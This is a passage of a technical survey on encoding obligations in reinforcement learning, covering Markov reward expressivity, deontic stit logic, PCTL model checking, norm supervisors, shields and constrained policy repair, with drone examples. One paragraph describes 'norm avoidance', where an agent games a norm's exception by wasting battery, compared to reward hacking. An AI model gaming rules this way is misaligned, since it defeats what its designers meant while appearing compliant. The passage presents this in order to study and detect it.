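An ordinary reward in an MDP is Markov, meaning it depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) examines three kinds of task, one of which is to follow any policy from a set of acceptable ones. For each kind, the paper proves that no Markov reward can express some of the tasks. It also gives efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward whenever one exists.

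A probability requirement can be a task of this sort. Suppose the drone has to pass two playgrounds in turn. At each it can take a short route, which crosses the playground with probability 0.2, or a long route, which never does. Both routes take the same number of moves, and they meet again before the next choice. The drone must avoid both playgrounds with probability at least 0.75. If it takes the long route twice, it avoids both with probability 1, and if it takes the short route once, the probability is 0.8. Only taking the short route twice violates the requirement, because the probability is then 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

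No Markov reward makes the three acceptable combinations optimal without also making "short, short" optimal. The drone's expected total reward is the sum of its expected rewards on the two legs. If "long, long" and "short, long" are equally good, the long and short ways must have the same expected reward on the first leg. If "long, long" and "long, short" are equally good, the two ways must have the same expected reward on the second leg. Then "short, short" has the same expected total as the others, so it is optimal too.

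The problem is worse when a policy can choose at random. In the two-route city without a fine, a drone satisfies the requirement if it takes the long route with probability at least 0.25. Its expected reward is linear in that probability, so either 0 or 1 is the only optimum, or all probabilities are equally good. No reward, even one that depends on the whole flight, can therefore make the optimal policies exactly those with a probability of at least 0.25.

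The same difficulty appears in the general theory. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) reports that a Markov reward can represent someone's preferences over policies only if those preferences satisfy a condition about time and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for ranking options by expected value. One axiom, independence, implies that if the long route is better than the short one, it is also better than a random mixture of the two. But a designer who only wants the threshold met finds the long route and a suitable mixture equally acceptable.

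*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives exact conditions for three further classes of task: those with several objectives, such as fast delivery and a safe playground; those that involve an attitude to risk; and "modal" tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does.

A designer may not need the optimal policies to match the acceptable ones exactly. It may be enough that every optimal policy satisfies the requirement. For a single known model of the two-route city this is easy, since any fine above 3.5 points will do. But the fine depends on the wind. If the short route crosses the playground with probability a and the long route with a smaller probability b, the long route is optimal only if the fine is greater than

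(1 − a) / (a − b).

The necessary fine is 3.5 when a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, and 37 when a = 0.26 and b = 0.24. The requirement still separates the two routes in the second case, because one avoids the playground with probability 0.74 and the other with 0.76. As a and b approach 0.25 from either side, the necessary fine grows without limit, so no single fine works for every wind.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that, for goals such as "reach the hospital" or "never enter the playground", no translation into discounted rewards guarantees that an optimal policy for the reward is also optimal for the goal when the transition probabilities are unknown. This holds even if a finite automaton tracks earlier events and adjusts the rewards.

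Discounting causes the trouble. Suppose one route reaches the hospital in one move with probability 0.9 and otherwise never, and another always gets there in four moves. If the only reward is 1 point for arriving and γ is 0.95, the risky route is worth 0.9 and the certain one 0.95³, or about 0.86. Raising γ to 0.99 correctly ranks the certain route higher, but the risky route ranks higher again if its probability of success is 0.98.

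Similar limits apply to linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes single runs and can state conditions such as "visit the depot again and again". *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that no algorithm can reliably learn LTL goals that have no deadline without restrictions on the environment. Other researchers had found reward settings that yield the best policy, but these depend on the transition probabilities, which the learner does not know. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) avoids discounting and translates such goals into rewards that the agent averages over an infinite run.

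### The circle

Makarova and Abbas know of the impossibility results for LTL and suspect that these extend to PCTL. The extension is not automatic, because each logic can express things the other cannot. The two playgrounds confirm their suspicion for the stricter demand that the optimal policies be exactly those that satisfy the requirement.

If no ordinary reward can serve as R_d, the values have to attach to whole histories. Makarova and Abbas see no philosophical objection to this, though the agent may need unlimited memory to work out which history it is on. But they admit that assigning the values is circular. The agent ought to do what holds in the best histories, which are those with the highest value, but assigning the values requires a logical description of which histories are best. The values then seem superfluous, which, they write, "goes against the basic premise of oughts in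 stit logics".

The two playgrounds illustrate this circularity. If the drone's choices are not random, a reward based on whole flights can make exactly the right combinations optimal by penalizing only flights that take the short way twice. But a designer knows to penalize that combination only after calculating that 0.64 is less than 0.75. The designer therefore derives the penalty from the requirement, so the penalty cannot be the reason for it.

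The same problem arises with ordinary rewards. Suppose a designer raises the fine for the two-route drone until the check for a strategic obligation succeeds, and stops at 4 points. This builds the requirement into the reward. The drone now has the obligation, but the check has only confirmed that the designer adjusted the fine correctly. If the designer had instead set the fine at 4 points by estimating the harm a crossing does, without looking at the threshold, the check could have failed, so its success would give some independent support for the requirement.

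## Side effects, conditions and violated obligations

Once a designer has chosen a reward, it determines all of the agent's obligations, including many that the designer never thought about. In 2022, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas proved several laws about how these obligations relate to one another. If O(A) abbreviates "the agent ought to see to it that A", the laws are:

- Ought implies can: if O(A), then some available action guarantees A.
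- Conjunction: O(A ∧ B) holds exactly when O(A) and O(B) both hold.
- Necessitation: O(A) holds for every A that is true whatever happens.
- Equivalence: if A and B are logically equivalent, O(A) holds exactly when O(B) does.
- No conflicts: O(A) and O(¬A) never hold together.

All of them follow from the definition of O(A), which says that every optimal action guarantees A. For example, if every optimal action guarantees A and every optimal action guarantees B, then every optimal action guarantees both. The same proofs work for strategic obligations, with optimal policies in place of optimal actions.

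When obligations set minimum probabilities for two outcomes, the conjunction law requires both minimums to be met, but the outcomes may still occur together less often than either minimum. Suppose a drone ought to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.9 and ought to arrive on time with probability at least 0.9. If 10% of its flights cross the playground and a different 10% arrive late, the drone meets both obligations but avoids the playground and arrives on time on only 80% of its flights.

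### Side effects and Ross's paradox

Deontic inheritance follows from these laws. If A entails B, then A is equivalent to A ∧ B, so O(A) implies O(A ∧ B), which implies O(B) by the conjunction law.

Side effects count as obligations even when they don't follow from anything the designer wanted. With the fine of 5 points, the drone's only optimal policy takes the long route, so the drone ought to fly over the river with probability at least 0.9, although the reward includes no points for flying over rivers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a nurse robot. Its designer checks that it ought to help a patient eventually, and is surprised to find that it also ought to speed away to the next patient afterwards with probability at least 0.4.

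People ordinarily blame an agent for failing to do what it ought to do, but nobody would blame the drone for taking an equally good route that did not cross the river. If the engineers added such a route to the model, the two routes would tie and the obligation to fly over the river would disappear. The obligation to avoid the playground with probability 0.75 would remain, provided the new route also avoided it often enough. Adding alternatives is therefore one way to separate what the reward favours from side effects.

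Ross's paradox also follows. If one ought to post a letter, then one ought to post it or burn it, because posting it entails posting it or burning it. Pasotti (2015), in *Chisholm's Paradox in Action Deontic Logics*, traces the paradox to the word "or", which in ordinary speech suggests that either option is allowed. In EAU, O(post or burn) does not make burning the letter permissible, though someone who reads it in a list of obligations might think it does.

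Ross's paradox has a numerical version. If the drone ought to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.9, it also ought to avoid it with probability at least 0.1, and the weaker obligation seems to permit carelessness. Reporting only the strongest bound avoids this problem. This is easy for a strategic obligation with one optimal policy, because Storm can compute the exact probability in the chain that policy induces.

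*A Logical Analysis of Normative Reasoning* (van Berkel, 2023) uses deliberative obligations, which add the condition that A could turn out false. This condition removes trivial obligations, as a rule in van Berkel and Lyon's logic does, and also removes some weak bounds. In the two-route city without the detour, every policy avoids the playground with probability at least 0.7, so the bound of 0.1 is no longer an obligation, but the bound of 0.75 still is. The river obligation also remains, because the drone could have taken the short route.

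### Searching for obligations worth reading

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's pilot study on the grid with a cliff, mentioned earlier, tried to find the few obligations that a designer would want to read. Each move on the grid succeeded with probability 0.7 and slipped in each of the other three directions with probability 0.1. Each of the four students went through three stages:

1. The student scored ten randomly generated true obligations from 0 to 100 for interest.
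2. In each of 20 rounds, the program used the scores so far to predict which new formulas the student would like. It discarded those that the model checker found false, and the student scored the best of the rest.
3. The program generated ten final obligations and mixed them with ten random ones, and the student scored all twenty.

The generated obligations had a mean score of 66, against 13 for the random formulas, and on average they made up 95% of the quarter of formulas that a student scored highest. But this was an easy comparison, because most of the random formulas were trivial. The program's predictions correlated with the students' scores at 0.77 over all the formulas, but at only 0.16 over the generated ones. It had learned to tell interesting formulas from trivial ones, but not to rank the interesting ones. Random deliberative obligations would have been a better comparison.

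The program also tended to propose variations on a formula the student had already liked, and it had trouble learning that a tight probability bound is more interesting than a loose one. Still, the search might be useful. For example, it found that the agent ought to visit a particular cell next to the start with probability at least 0.6. The cell is unimportant in itself, but the obligation shows which way around the wall the agent sets out.

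### Conflicts the logic cannot express

The law against conflicting obligations is needed partly for a technical reason. If O(A) and O(¬A) both held, the conjunction law would give O(A ∧ ¬A). A contradiction entails everything, so the agent would be obligated to do everything, and a checker would return "true" for every formula. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also prove that one agent cannot be obligated to ensure A while another is obligated to ensure ¬A, because stit logic requires every combination of their choices to be possible.

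The logic does not allow dilemmas, so it can hide a hard choice. In the 2024 paper, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas describe the drone as facing a "moral conflict" between delivering quickly and protecting third parties. With the fine of 5, the long route has the higher value, 7.5 against 7.2, and the drone's obligations do not reflect the patient's longer wait. If two patients needed the same heart and the reward valued them equally, the drone ought to deliver it to one or the other, and it would violate no obligation whichever it chose. Many people would say the hospital still owed the other patient something.

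A designer can find some of these conflicts by checking the parts of the reward separately. If only speed counts, the short route is optimal, and the drone ought to keep its probability of avoiding the playground at or below 0.7. If only the fine counts, the long route is optimal, and the drone ought to raise that probability to at least 0.75. The drone cannot meet both obligations, although the law still holds within each model. Comparing the two results shows the designer the trade-off in the combined reward. Makarova and Abbas keep the mission and the norm separate, and leave conflicts between norms for later work.

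### Conditional obligations

Many norms apply only under a condition. In the windy city, the drone may pass a checkpoint where staff inspect its cargo, and it might then be acceptable for it to fly over the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as an obligation to satisfy

P≥0.75[F playground] → P≥0.9[F checkpoint].

The formula compares two probabilities, each taken over all runs. It does not require every flight over the playground to include a visit to the checkpoint, and the order of the two events does not matter. Any drone that crosses the playground with probability below 0.75 satisfies the formula even if it never visits the checkpoint.

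It is better to bound the probability of the bad event itself, which is that the drone gets to the playground before it has been to the checkpoint:

P≤0.25[¬checkpoint U playground].

This formula allows flights that avoid both places as well as flights that visit the checkpoint first. The similar-looking path formula ¬playground U checkpoint would be too strict, because it is false on every flight that skips the checkpoint, including those that stay away from the playground. Three imaginary drones show how far the published formula and the until-formula can differ:

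| What the drone does | Published formula | Until-formula |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the playground on 70% of flights and never visits the checkpoint | true | false (bad event 0.7) |
| Always crosses the playground first and visits the checkpoint afterwards | true | false (bad event 1) |
| Visits the checkpoint and then crosses the playground on 80% of flights, and avoids both on the rest | false | true (bad event 0) |

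To find a policy that satisfies their formula, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas compared a policy that avoids the playground with one that visits the checkpoint. The first had an expected total reward of just under 120 and the second less than 40, so they chose the first. They explain in a footnote that the checkpoint policy did badly because it had no memory. After the inspection, the drone should switch to the faster northern route, but a memoryless policy has to repeat its earlier action whenever it returns to the same cell. With memory, they write, visiting the checkpoint would have been the better choice.

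The usual remedy is to add the memory to the state. One extra bit, "has visited the checkpoint", at most doubles the number of states, and a memoryless policy on the larger model can then act differently before and after the visit. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) do this with a small automaton for each norm. They give the automaton states to a neural network as extra inputs instead of listing the combined states in a table, because ten norms with two automaton states each would multiply the number of states by up to 1,024.

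The bit is needed only for choosing a good policy. Storm can check the until-formula on the chain of a memoryless drone without it.

### After a violation

A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when an agent violates another obligation. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that such obligations cause trouble in deontic logic. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) gives a version of his problem in which a manager ought to review the budget. If she reviews it, she ought to submit it for approval, and if she does not, she ought not to submit it. When she does not review it, standard deontic logic implies that she ought to submit it, because she ought to review it and ought to submit it if she does. It also implies that she ought not to submit it, because she has not reviewed it.

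Pasotti finds the first of these conclusions suspect because it depends on the assumption that she does what she ought to do. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* accepts a conclusion about what someone ought to do only if it is consistent with the facts. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) lists other proposals from the past fifty years, including obligations that change over time and operators for "B is obligatory given A".

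In EAU, the manager's two obligations do not conflict because they hold at different moments. Before she decides, the best course is to review the budget and submit it. Later, once she has failed to review it, the best remaining course is not to submit it.

This works only if the violation comes first. In Chisholm's original example, a man ought to go and help his neighbours. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming, and if he does not go, he ought not to tell them. As Pasotti points out, he would normally tell them before he sets out. EAU assumes he will choose well later, so under EAU he ought to tell them even if he is going to stay at home, which is the same problem as in the Professor Procrastinate example.

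In a third case, the "gentle murderer", the agent decides whether to kill and how in a single choice. One ought not to kill, but if one does kill, one ought to do it gently. EAU gives only the obligation not to kill. But the quality function still ranks the other actions, so one can delete every action that does not kill and check the reduced model. If killing gently has the higher quality, it is obligatory in that model.

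All these cases need values that still distinguish better from worse after a violation. Van Berkel proves that, under Horty's dominance ordering, values of only 1 and 0 are not enough. In an example with two agents, every assignment of these values leaves some later moment at which all histories have the same value, so no deliberative obligation can arise there. The drone's requirement has a similar weakness. Once the drone is over the playground, "never over the playground" is false for that run, whether the drone leaves at once or hovers there for an hour. A reward that penalises every move still favours leaving.

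### The windy-drone check

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested a contrary-to-duty obligation in the larger windy city. They put a high reward on the checkpoint, which gave the drone an obligation to reach it on the next move with probability at least 0.7. They count slipping north towards the playground as a violation, after which the drone should have an obligation to return to the start with probability at least 0.6, so that it can try again. To check this, they forced the drone north and tested the second obligation from there. In general, they recommend finding the states that would indicate a violation and checking the agent's obligations in each.

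But a slip north does not violate the original obligation, which only required the drone to make its chance of reaching the checkpoint at least 0.7. The drone met this requirement by choosing to fly towards the checkpoint, and the slip was part of the remaining 0.3. The outcome of a single flight cannot violate such an obligation, since even a drone that always chooses correctly sometimes slips. The drone would have violated it by choosing to fly north, which would have made reaching the checkpoint much less likely.

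The check therefore shows what the drone ought to do after bad luck as well as after a bad choice. In an MDP, the drone is in the same state either way, so it has the same obligations. This is enough for getting back on course, but some obligations depend on fault, such as reporting an error or compensating someone. To express those, the modeller has to record in the state which action the drone chose.

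Makarova and Abbas point to another approach, a probabilistic stit logic that defines an action's success relative to the agent's beliefs about its chances. Such a logic lets one judge the drone by what it tried to do. Designers who care about results would still want to know what happens after a slip, because the drone ends up just as close to the playground whatever it was trying to do.

A trained network needs the same kind of test. COOL-MC leaves out states that the network cannot reach, so an engineer may have to start the check from the northern cell to find out how the network would recover there.

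### Writing the norms down

Other researchers begin with explicit norms instead of deriving obligations from the reward. Neufeld (2023), in *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built a "normative supervisor" that uses defeasible deontic logic, in which a rule holds unless an exception or a stronger rule defeats it. In one example, a travelling merchant must not pick up wood, because that counts as deforestation, but it may do so if it is not carrying any wood yet. At every step, the supervisor works as follows:

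1. It translates the current state into facts, such as "carrying wood".
2. A theorem prover works out which actions the norms forbid given those facts.
3. The supervisor removes these actions, and the agent takes the remaining action with the highest learned value.
4. If every action breaks some norm, the supervisor offers the lesser evil.

The supervisor can thus handle conflicts and violations that EAU cannot express. In another of Neufeld's examples, a "pacifist" merchant must avoid dangerous areas, but if it is in one, it must negotiate with the bandits. When Neufeld translated both norms into linear temporal logic, the merchant could not leave the area around its home. Without the first norm, it could leave, but its best route went through both dangerous areas. In defeasible logic, the second norm can apply without cancelling the first.

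The supervisor's main weakness is that it checks only the current step. At the river, it could stop the drone from taking the detour, because that move is certain to end over the playground. At the depot, both routes may cross the playground, and the supervisor doesn't have the probabilities it would need to choose a 0.1 chance of crossing over a 0.3 chance. It would choose the long route for safety only if someone had written a norm that favoured it.

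Training can look further ahead. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the agent violates a norm. They do not reward compliance, because an agent could then prolong its run to collect more of it. The 2026 work by Neufeld and colleagues extends this method to deep networks in the video game Pac-Man, where the player eats food pellets and can sometimes eat ghosts. A "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, while a "hungry" norm requires eating one before the score reaches 100. A contrary-to-duty norm requires Pac-Man to stop for one turn after eating a ghost. The table gives the average number of violations per game for one training method:

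| Norms in training | Hungry | Vegan | Stop after eating | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.727 | 3.644 | 3.388 | 1,498 |
| Hungry and vegan | 0.036 | 1.032 | not included | 909 |
| All three | 0.033 | 1.099 | 0.003 | 1,030 |

No agent can satisfy both conflicting norms, so the best possible result is to eat exactly one ghost in time and then stop for a turn. The trained agent nearly always did this. The violation count keeps the conflict visible, since the agent broke the vegan norm about once per game, whereas under EAU the only obligation would be to do whatever scored best on the combined reward.

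The penalties still have to settle the conflict. A strict ranking of norms can have absurd results. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never leaves the garage because any trip risks a collision. They searched for penalties that allow slightly more violations of an important norm in exchange for many fewer violations of a lesser one. EAU makes the same kind of trade-off when it averages over outcomes, so any objection to that trade-off in EAU also applies here.

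Exceptions to a norm can also give an agent an incentive to misuse them. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance" and compares it to reward hacking. For instance, if a drone may cross the playground when its battery is low, it might learn to waste power on the way there. It would comply with the norm as written on every flight, so counting violations would not reveal the problem. The designer could detect it by using a model checker to compute the probability that the drone reaches the playground with a low battery, then comparing this with the probability for a drone without the exception.

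## Changing a policy that fails the check

When a trained drone fails its requirement, its designers can change the reward and train it again, but the new reward may have side effects of its own, and for some requirements no reward makes exactly the right policies optimal. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's 2024 paper leaves the reward alone and changes the policy. It looks for the policy with the highest value among those that satisfy the requirement φ:

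maximise Vπ(s₀) over all policies π whose induced chain makes φ true at the start s₀.

Makarova and Abbas take up the same problem in 2025 with a different algorithm.

In the two-route city without a fine, the short route fails the requirement to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, but a drone that chooses between the routes at random can meet it. If it takes the long route with probability p, then

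avoidance = 0.7 + 0.2p and value = 8.7 − 0.7p.

Flying the long route with probability p = 0.25 is enough to meet the requirement, and it gives the drone an expected score of 8.525 points per flight. This is 0.175 points less than always taking the short route. Always flying long would make the score 0.7 points lower.

This policy meets the threshold exactly, so it has no margin for errors in the model. And if engineers deploy the network so that it always takes its most likely action, the drone will fly short every time and fail the requirement again.

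### Why discounted costs are not enough

The problem resembles a constrained MDP, in which an agent maximises its expected reward while keeping the expected total of some cost below a limit. One could assign a cost of 1 to the drone's first entry into the playground. Without discounting, the expected cost is the probability that the drone ever enters the playground. But constrained MDPs usually discount costs as well as rewards. With γ = 0.9, a drone that is certain to enter the playground on its twentieth move has an expected cost of 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, which is well under a limit of 0.25.

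The requirement therefore calls for an undiscounted cost alongside a discounted reward. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) points out that the best policy may then need memory. Suppose a drone makes deliveries forever, and each time it can take a quick route that crosses a playground with probability 0.2 or a slow one that never does. The probability that it ever crosses the playground must stay below 0.25. If a memoryless drone takes the quick route with any positive probability, it will eventually cross the playground, so it must always take the slow route. A drone with memory can take the quick route on its first delivery and the slow one from then on.

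The computation also gets harder. Linear programming can solve an ordinary constrained MDP. The unknowns are the expected discounted number of times the agent takes each action in each state, and the expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these numbers. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) adds a second set of unknowns, which counts visits without discounting, to express a logical requirement. Both sets must describe the same policy, so each action's share of the visits to a state must be the same in both, and that condition is not linear. The paper avoids it by considering only deterministic policies and adding a yes-or-no variable for each action, which gives a mixed-integer program. The restriction to deterministic policies would rule out the drone's coin toss, and the method handles only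 requirements that must hold with probability 1.

### The gradient of the satisfaction probability

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas search numerically, treating the policy's action probabilities as adjustable parameters and calculating how the probability of satisfying the formula changes with each one. These rates of change form the gradient.

The method for calculating it comes from Badings, Junges and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sensitivity Analysis for Parametric Robust Markov Chains*. In matrix form, the model checker's equations for the probabilities x are x = Ax + b, where A contains the transition probabilities between states that are still undecided and b the probabilities of moving straight to the target. If A and b depend on a parameter, one can differentiate both sides. Gall, Hasuo and Seiller (2026), in *Log-Derivative Trick for Parametric Markov Chains*, write the result compactly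 as

∂x = (I − A)⁻¹ ( (∂A)x + ∂b ),

where ∂ stands for the derivative with respect to the parameter and I is the identity matrix. So after finding x, one solves a second linear system with the same matrix.

Take the version of the city in which the wind on the long route blows the drone back to the depot with probability 0.2. If x is the probability of crossing the playground from the depot, then

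x = (1 − p) · 0.3 + p · (0.1 + 0.2x).

Differentiating with respect to p gives

x′ = −0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2x + 0.2p · x′.

For a drone that always flies short, p = 0 and x = 0.3, so x′ = −0.14. Raising p by 0.01 therefore lowers the risk by about 0.0014. At p = 1, x′ = −0.22, so a search has to recompute the gradient as p changes.

Computing the derivative for each parameter requires solving a separate linear system, and a policy can have thousands of parameters. Badings and colleagues therefore wrote a linear program that finds the k parameters with the largest derivatives without computing the other derivatives. They report results for models with over a million states.

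In their running example, a vehicle crosses several types of terrain, and the derivative for one type is zero because the vehicle never drives on it. A gradient search over policies can miss an improvement for the same reason. Suppose the drone always flies short, and its network would take the detour over the playground if it reached the river. Changing its action at the river has no effect, since it never goes there. Flying long more often lowers the avoidance probability, because every long flight would cross the playground. The search therefore stops at an avoidance probability of 0.7, although changing both actions together would give 0.9.

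Gall and colleagues acknowledge that gradient methods cannot guarantee the best solution. Symbolic methods can, but according to them the best tools rarely scale beyond a few dozen parameters. They propose estimating the gradient from sampled runs when the model is too large for its equations to be solved. For the original two-route drone, one would score each flight 1 if it avoids the playground and 0 if it doesn't, then multiply the score by 1/p after a long flight and by −1/(1 − p) after a short one. At p = 0.25 these factors are 4 and −4/3, and the average is

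0.25 × 0.9 × 4 − 0.75 × 0.7 × 4/3 = 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2,

which is the correct slope. Single flights give anything from −4/3 to 4, so the estimate needs many samples. It can guide the search, but proving that the final policy meets its requirement still means solving the chain's equations at least once.

### Line, average and alternation

The gradient of the satisfaction probability usually points away from high reward, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tried three ways of balancing the two. A line search starts from the reward-optimal policy and moves in a straight line towards higher satisfaction until the policy meets the bound. Averaging takes each step in the average direction of the reward and satisfaction gradients. Alternation switches between steps for reward and steps for satisfaction.

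On the two-route drone, the line search finds the best policy, because there is only one line to follow and the search stops at p = 0.25. In a larger model, the search changes the action probabilities in many states in fixed proportions, so it may make the policy more cautious in states where caution loses a lot of reward and does little to meet the obligation.

Averaging works badly for this drone because the result depends on the unit of the reward. The slopes are −0.7 for reward and 0.2 for satisfaction, so their average is −0.25, and the drone moves towards the short route and fails. If the designers counted the reward in units of ten points, the slopes would be −0.07 and 0.2, and the drone would move all the way to the long route. Neither version stops at 0.25. With alternation, the drone stays close to 0.25 if it takes small steps, towards reward whenever it satisfies the requirement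 and towards satisfaction whenever it does not.

In the larger windy city, the reward-optimal policy has a utility of 142. When the drone must avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75, averaging found a policy with a utility just under 110, and alternation found one with almost 120. The requirement therefore lowers the drone's best achievable utility by at most about 16%. This is an upper bound because neither search is guaranteed to find the best compliant policy.

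Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tested the method on 24 randomly generated gridworlds. The average probability of satisfying the requirement levelled out below the threshold, so in at least some worlds the search ended with a policy that still failed. Success on the windy city therefore does not guarantee that the method works elsewhere, and each changed policy needs its own check.

### Shields

Another approach leaves the policy as it is and adds a shield, a program that checks each action the agent selects against a model of the environment and blocks or replaces the unsafe ones. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning, for requirements written in temporal logic. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) explains why they work well when a bad state must never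 occur. The shield allows an action if it leads only to states from which the agent can still stay safe. Checking each step makes the whole run safe, and the shield never interferes with a policy that was already safe.

Such a shield is useless at the drone's depot, because both routes may cross the playground. But once a requirement allows some risk, checking each step separately no longer works. In the earlier example with two playgrounds, the short way crosses each with probability 0.2, and the drone must avoid both with probability at least 0.75. A shield that allows every action with a risk of at most 0.25 allows the short way both times. If the drone takes it both times, it avoids both playgrounds with probability only 0.64.

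Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this by passing a risk budget, which they call a safety level, from state to state. The drone starts with a budget of 0.25. Whenever it acts, it assigns a budget to each possible next state, under two conditions:

- The average of the new budgets, weighted by the transition probabilities, is no higher than the current budget.
- No state gets a budget below the lowest risk that any policy could achieve from there.

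If the drone takes the short way past the first playground, it has a 0.2 probability of crossing it, which uses 0.2 of the budget. The other 0.05 is left for the 80% of flights that got past safely, so each of them has a budget of 0.05/0.8 = 0.0625. A second short way has a risk of 0.2, so the drone can't take it every time, but it can take it with probability 0.3125, which brings the total risk to exactly 0.25. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every memoryless policy in the model with budgets, where the budget serves as the policy's memory, satisfies the original bound both during training and afterwards.

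The budgets make the agent plan its risks in advance. Heck and colleagues prove that a shield that only watches what an arbitrary policy does cannot be both safe and free of unnecessary interference. In their example, chance sends an agent to one of two states with equal probability, and each state has an action that leads to disaster. The limit on the probability of disaster is 0.5, so a policy may take the bad action in one of the states but not in both. When the agent takes the bad action in the first state, the shield can't observe what it would have done in the second. If the shield allows the bad action in both states, it allows an unsafe policy, and if it blocks it in either state, it interferes with a safe one.

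Shea-Blymyer and Abbas used shields as a comparison in the 24 gridworlds. When they removed the shield from policies trained only with one, the probability of satisfying the requirement fell below 0.2. This is unsurprising, because training does little to discourage bad choices that never take effect. If a shield always replaces `short` with `long`, for instance, the network gets the same reward for selecting either, and it may still select `short` when the shield is gone.

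But a shield is meant to stay in place, so the result counts only against removing it. Engineers who keep the shield should check it together with the policy, since they will be deployed together. The shield also depends on a model of the environment. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes shields that hold for the worst transition probabilities within a given range. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, 2026) describes a method that recomputes the shield as the agent learns the probabilities.

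### Changing one action at a time

Makarova and Abbas adapt policy improvement, a standard way of solving MDPs that repeatedly switches to better actions. For a requirement with a lower bound λ, such as 0.75, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the requirement, such as one with the highest possible satisfaction probability.
2. Compute the value and the satisfaction probability of the current policy from every state.
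3. Visit a state s and compute, for each action there, the probability of satisfying the path formula if the agent takes that action now and then follows the current policy.
4. Discard the actions for which this probability is below λ, unless success from s is impossible anyway.
5. Switch to the remaining action with the highest value, if it improves on the current one.
6. Continue through the states until nothing changes.

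Step 5 can include an exploration rate ε. With probability ε, the program picks one of the remaining actions at random, even if this makes the policy worse, since that may lead to a better policy later.

The algorithm considers only deterministic policies. Makarova and Abbas justify this by noting that when an optimal policy exists, there is often a deterministic policy that is also optimal. This is true of ordinary MDPs, but under a probability requirement the best policy can be a randomized one. In the two-route city, the algorithm can return only the long route, worth 8.0, even though choosing the route by coin toss is worth 8.525.

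They tested it on a model with four states and a robot's grid with six, where they could find the true optimum by listing every policy. Without exploration, the results were:

| Model | Requirement | Value found | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four states | P≥0.4[F s₃] | 71.05 | 71.05 |
| Four states | P≥0.56[¬s₃ U s₂] | 69.98 | 69.98 |
| Six states | P≥0.3[F s₂] | 26.03 | 78.71 |
| Six states | P≥0.85[¬hazard U goal₂] | a local optimum | 168.42 |

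In the third row, the starting policy, worth 14.64, differed from an optimal one only in state s₄. The program visited s₁ first and switched the policy's action there, which raised the value to 26.03. It then left s₄ unchanged and never found the policy worth 78.71.

Exploration helped on the last task, but not reliably. Makarova and Abbas ran 100 trials at each of several exploration rates, and at the best rate, 0.4, only 42 reached the global optimum. That is a weak result for a model with six states, where listing all the policies is easy.

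### A gap in the feasibility proof

Makarova and Abbas also state a theorem that, without exploration, the algorithm always ends with a policy that satisfies the requirement and that no permitted change of a single action can improve. To prove that the requirement keeps holding, they rely on step 4, which admits only actions with a high enough satisfaction probability. But step 4 tests that probability from the state where the action changes, while the requirement concerns the probability from the start.

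Suppose the wind carries the drone over a playground immediately after take-off with probability 0.2, and otherwise the drone reaches the river. From the river, its current action always gets it to the hospital without crossing the playground. The drone avoids the playground with probability 0.8, so it satisfies a bound of 0.75. Now suppose the river also offers a faster action, which earns more reward and avoids the playground with probability 0.76. Since 0.76 is above 0.75, the algorithm admits this action and switches to it. The total probability falls to

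0.8 × 0.76 = 0.608,

and the policy violates the requirement. No later step repairs this, because the faster action still passes the test at the river. The appendices of the preprint explain how to compute the sets of states and the values, and list the program's iterations, but they add no test at the start. The theorem is therefore false for the algorithm as printed there.

The same rule can be too strict. If the drone reaches the river on only 10% of flights and otherwise flies safely to the hospital, an action at the river that avoids the playground with probability 0.5 still gives an overall probability of 0.95 of avoiding it. The algorithm rejects this action because 0.5 is below the 0.75 threshold. Exploration does not help because it chooses randomly from the same list of admitted actions. This also contradicts Makarova and Abbas's claim that with exploration the algorithm will eventually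 visit a globally optimal policy.

The values in the table are unaffected, since Makarova and Abbas checked separately whether the final policies satisfied their requirements. The algorithm is also easy to repair. Before accepting a change, the program can recompute the satisfaction probability from the start and compare it with the bound. It would then reject the policy with a probability of 0.608 and accept the one with 0.95. This requires solving one more linear system for each proposed change. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' budgets would also catch the first error, because the faster action has a risk of 0.24, which exceeds the drone's budget of 0.0625 at the river after accounting for the wind at take-off.

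## Models built from recorded experience

The checks described so far start from a finite MDP, which many control problems do not have. In cartpole, a standard test problem, a free-swinging joint attaches a pole to a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright and the cart on the track. The state consists of four real numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Storm solves one equation per state, but cartpole has infinitely many states.

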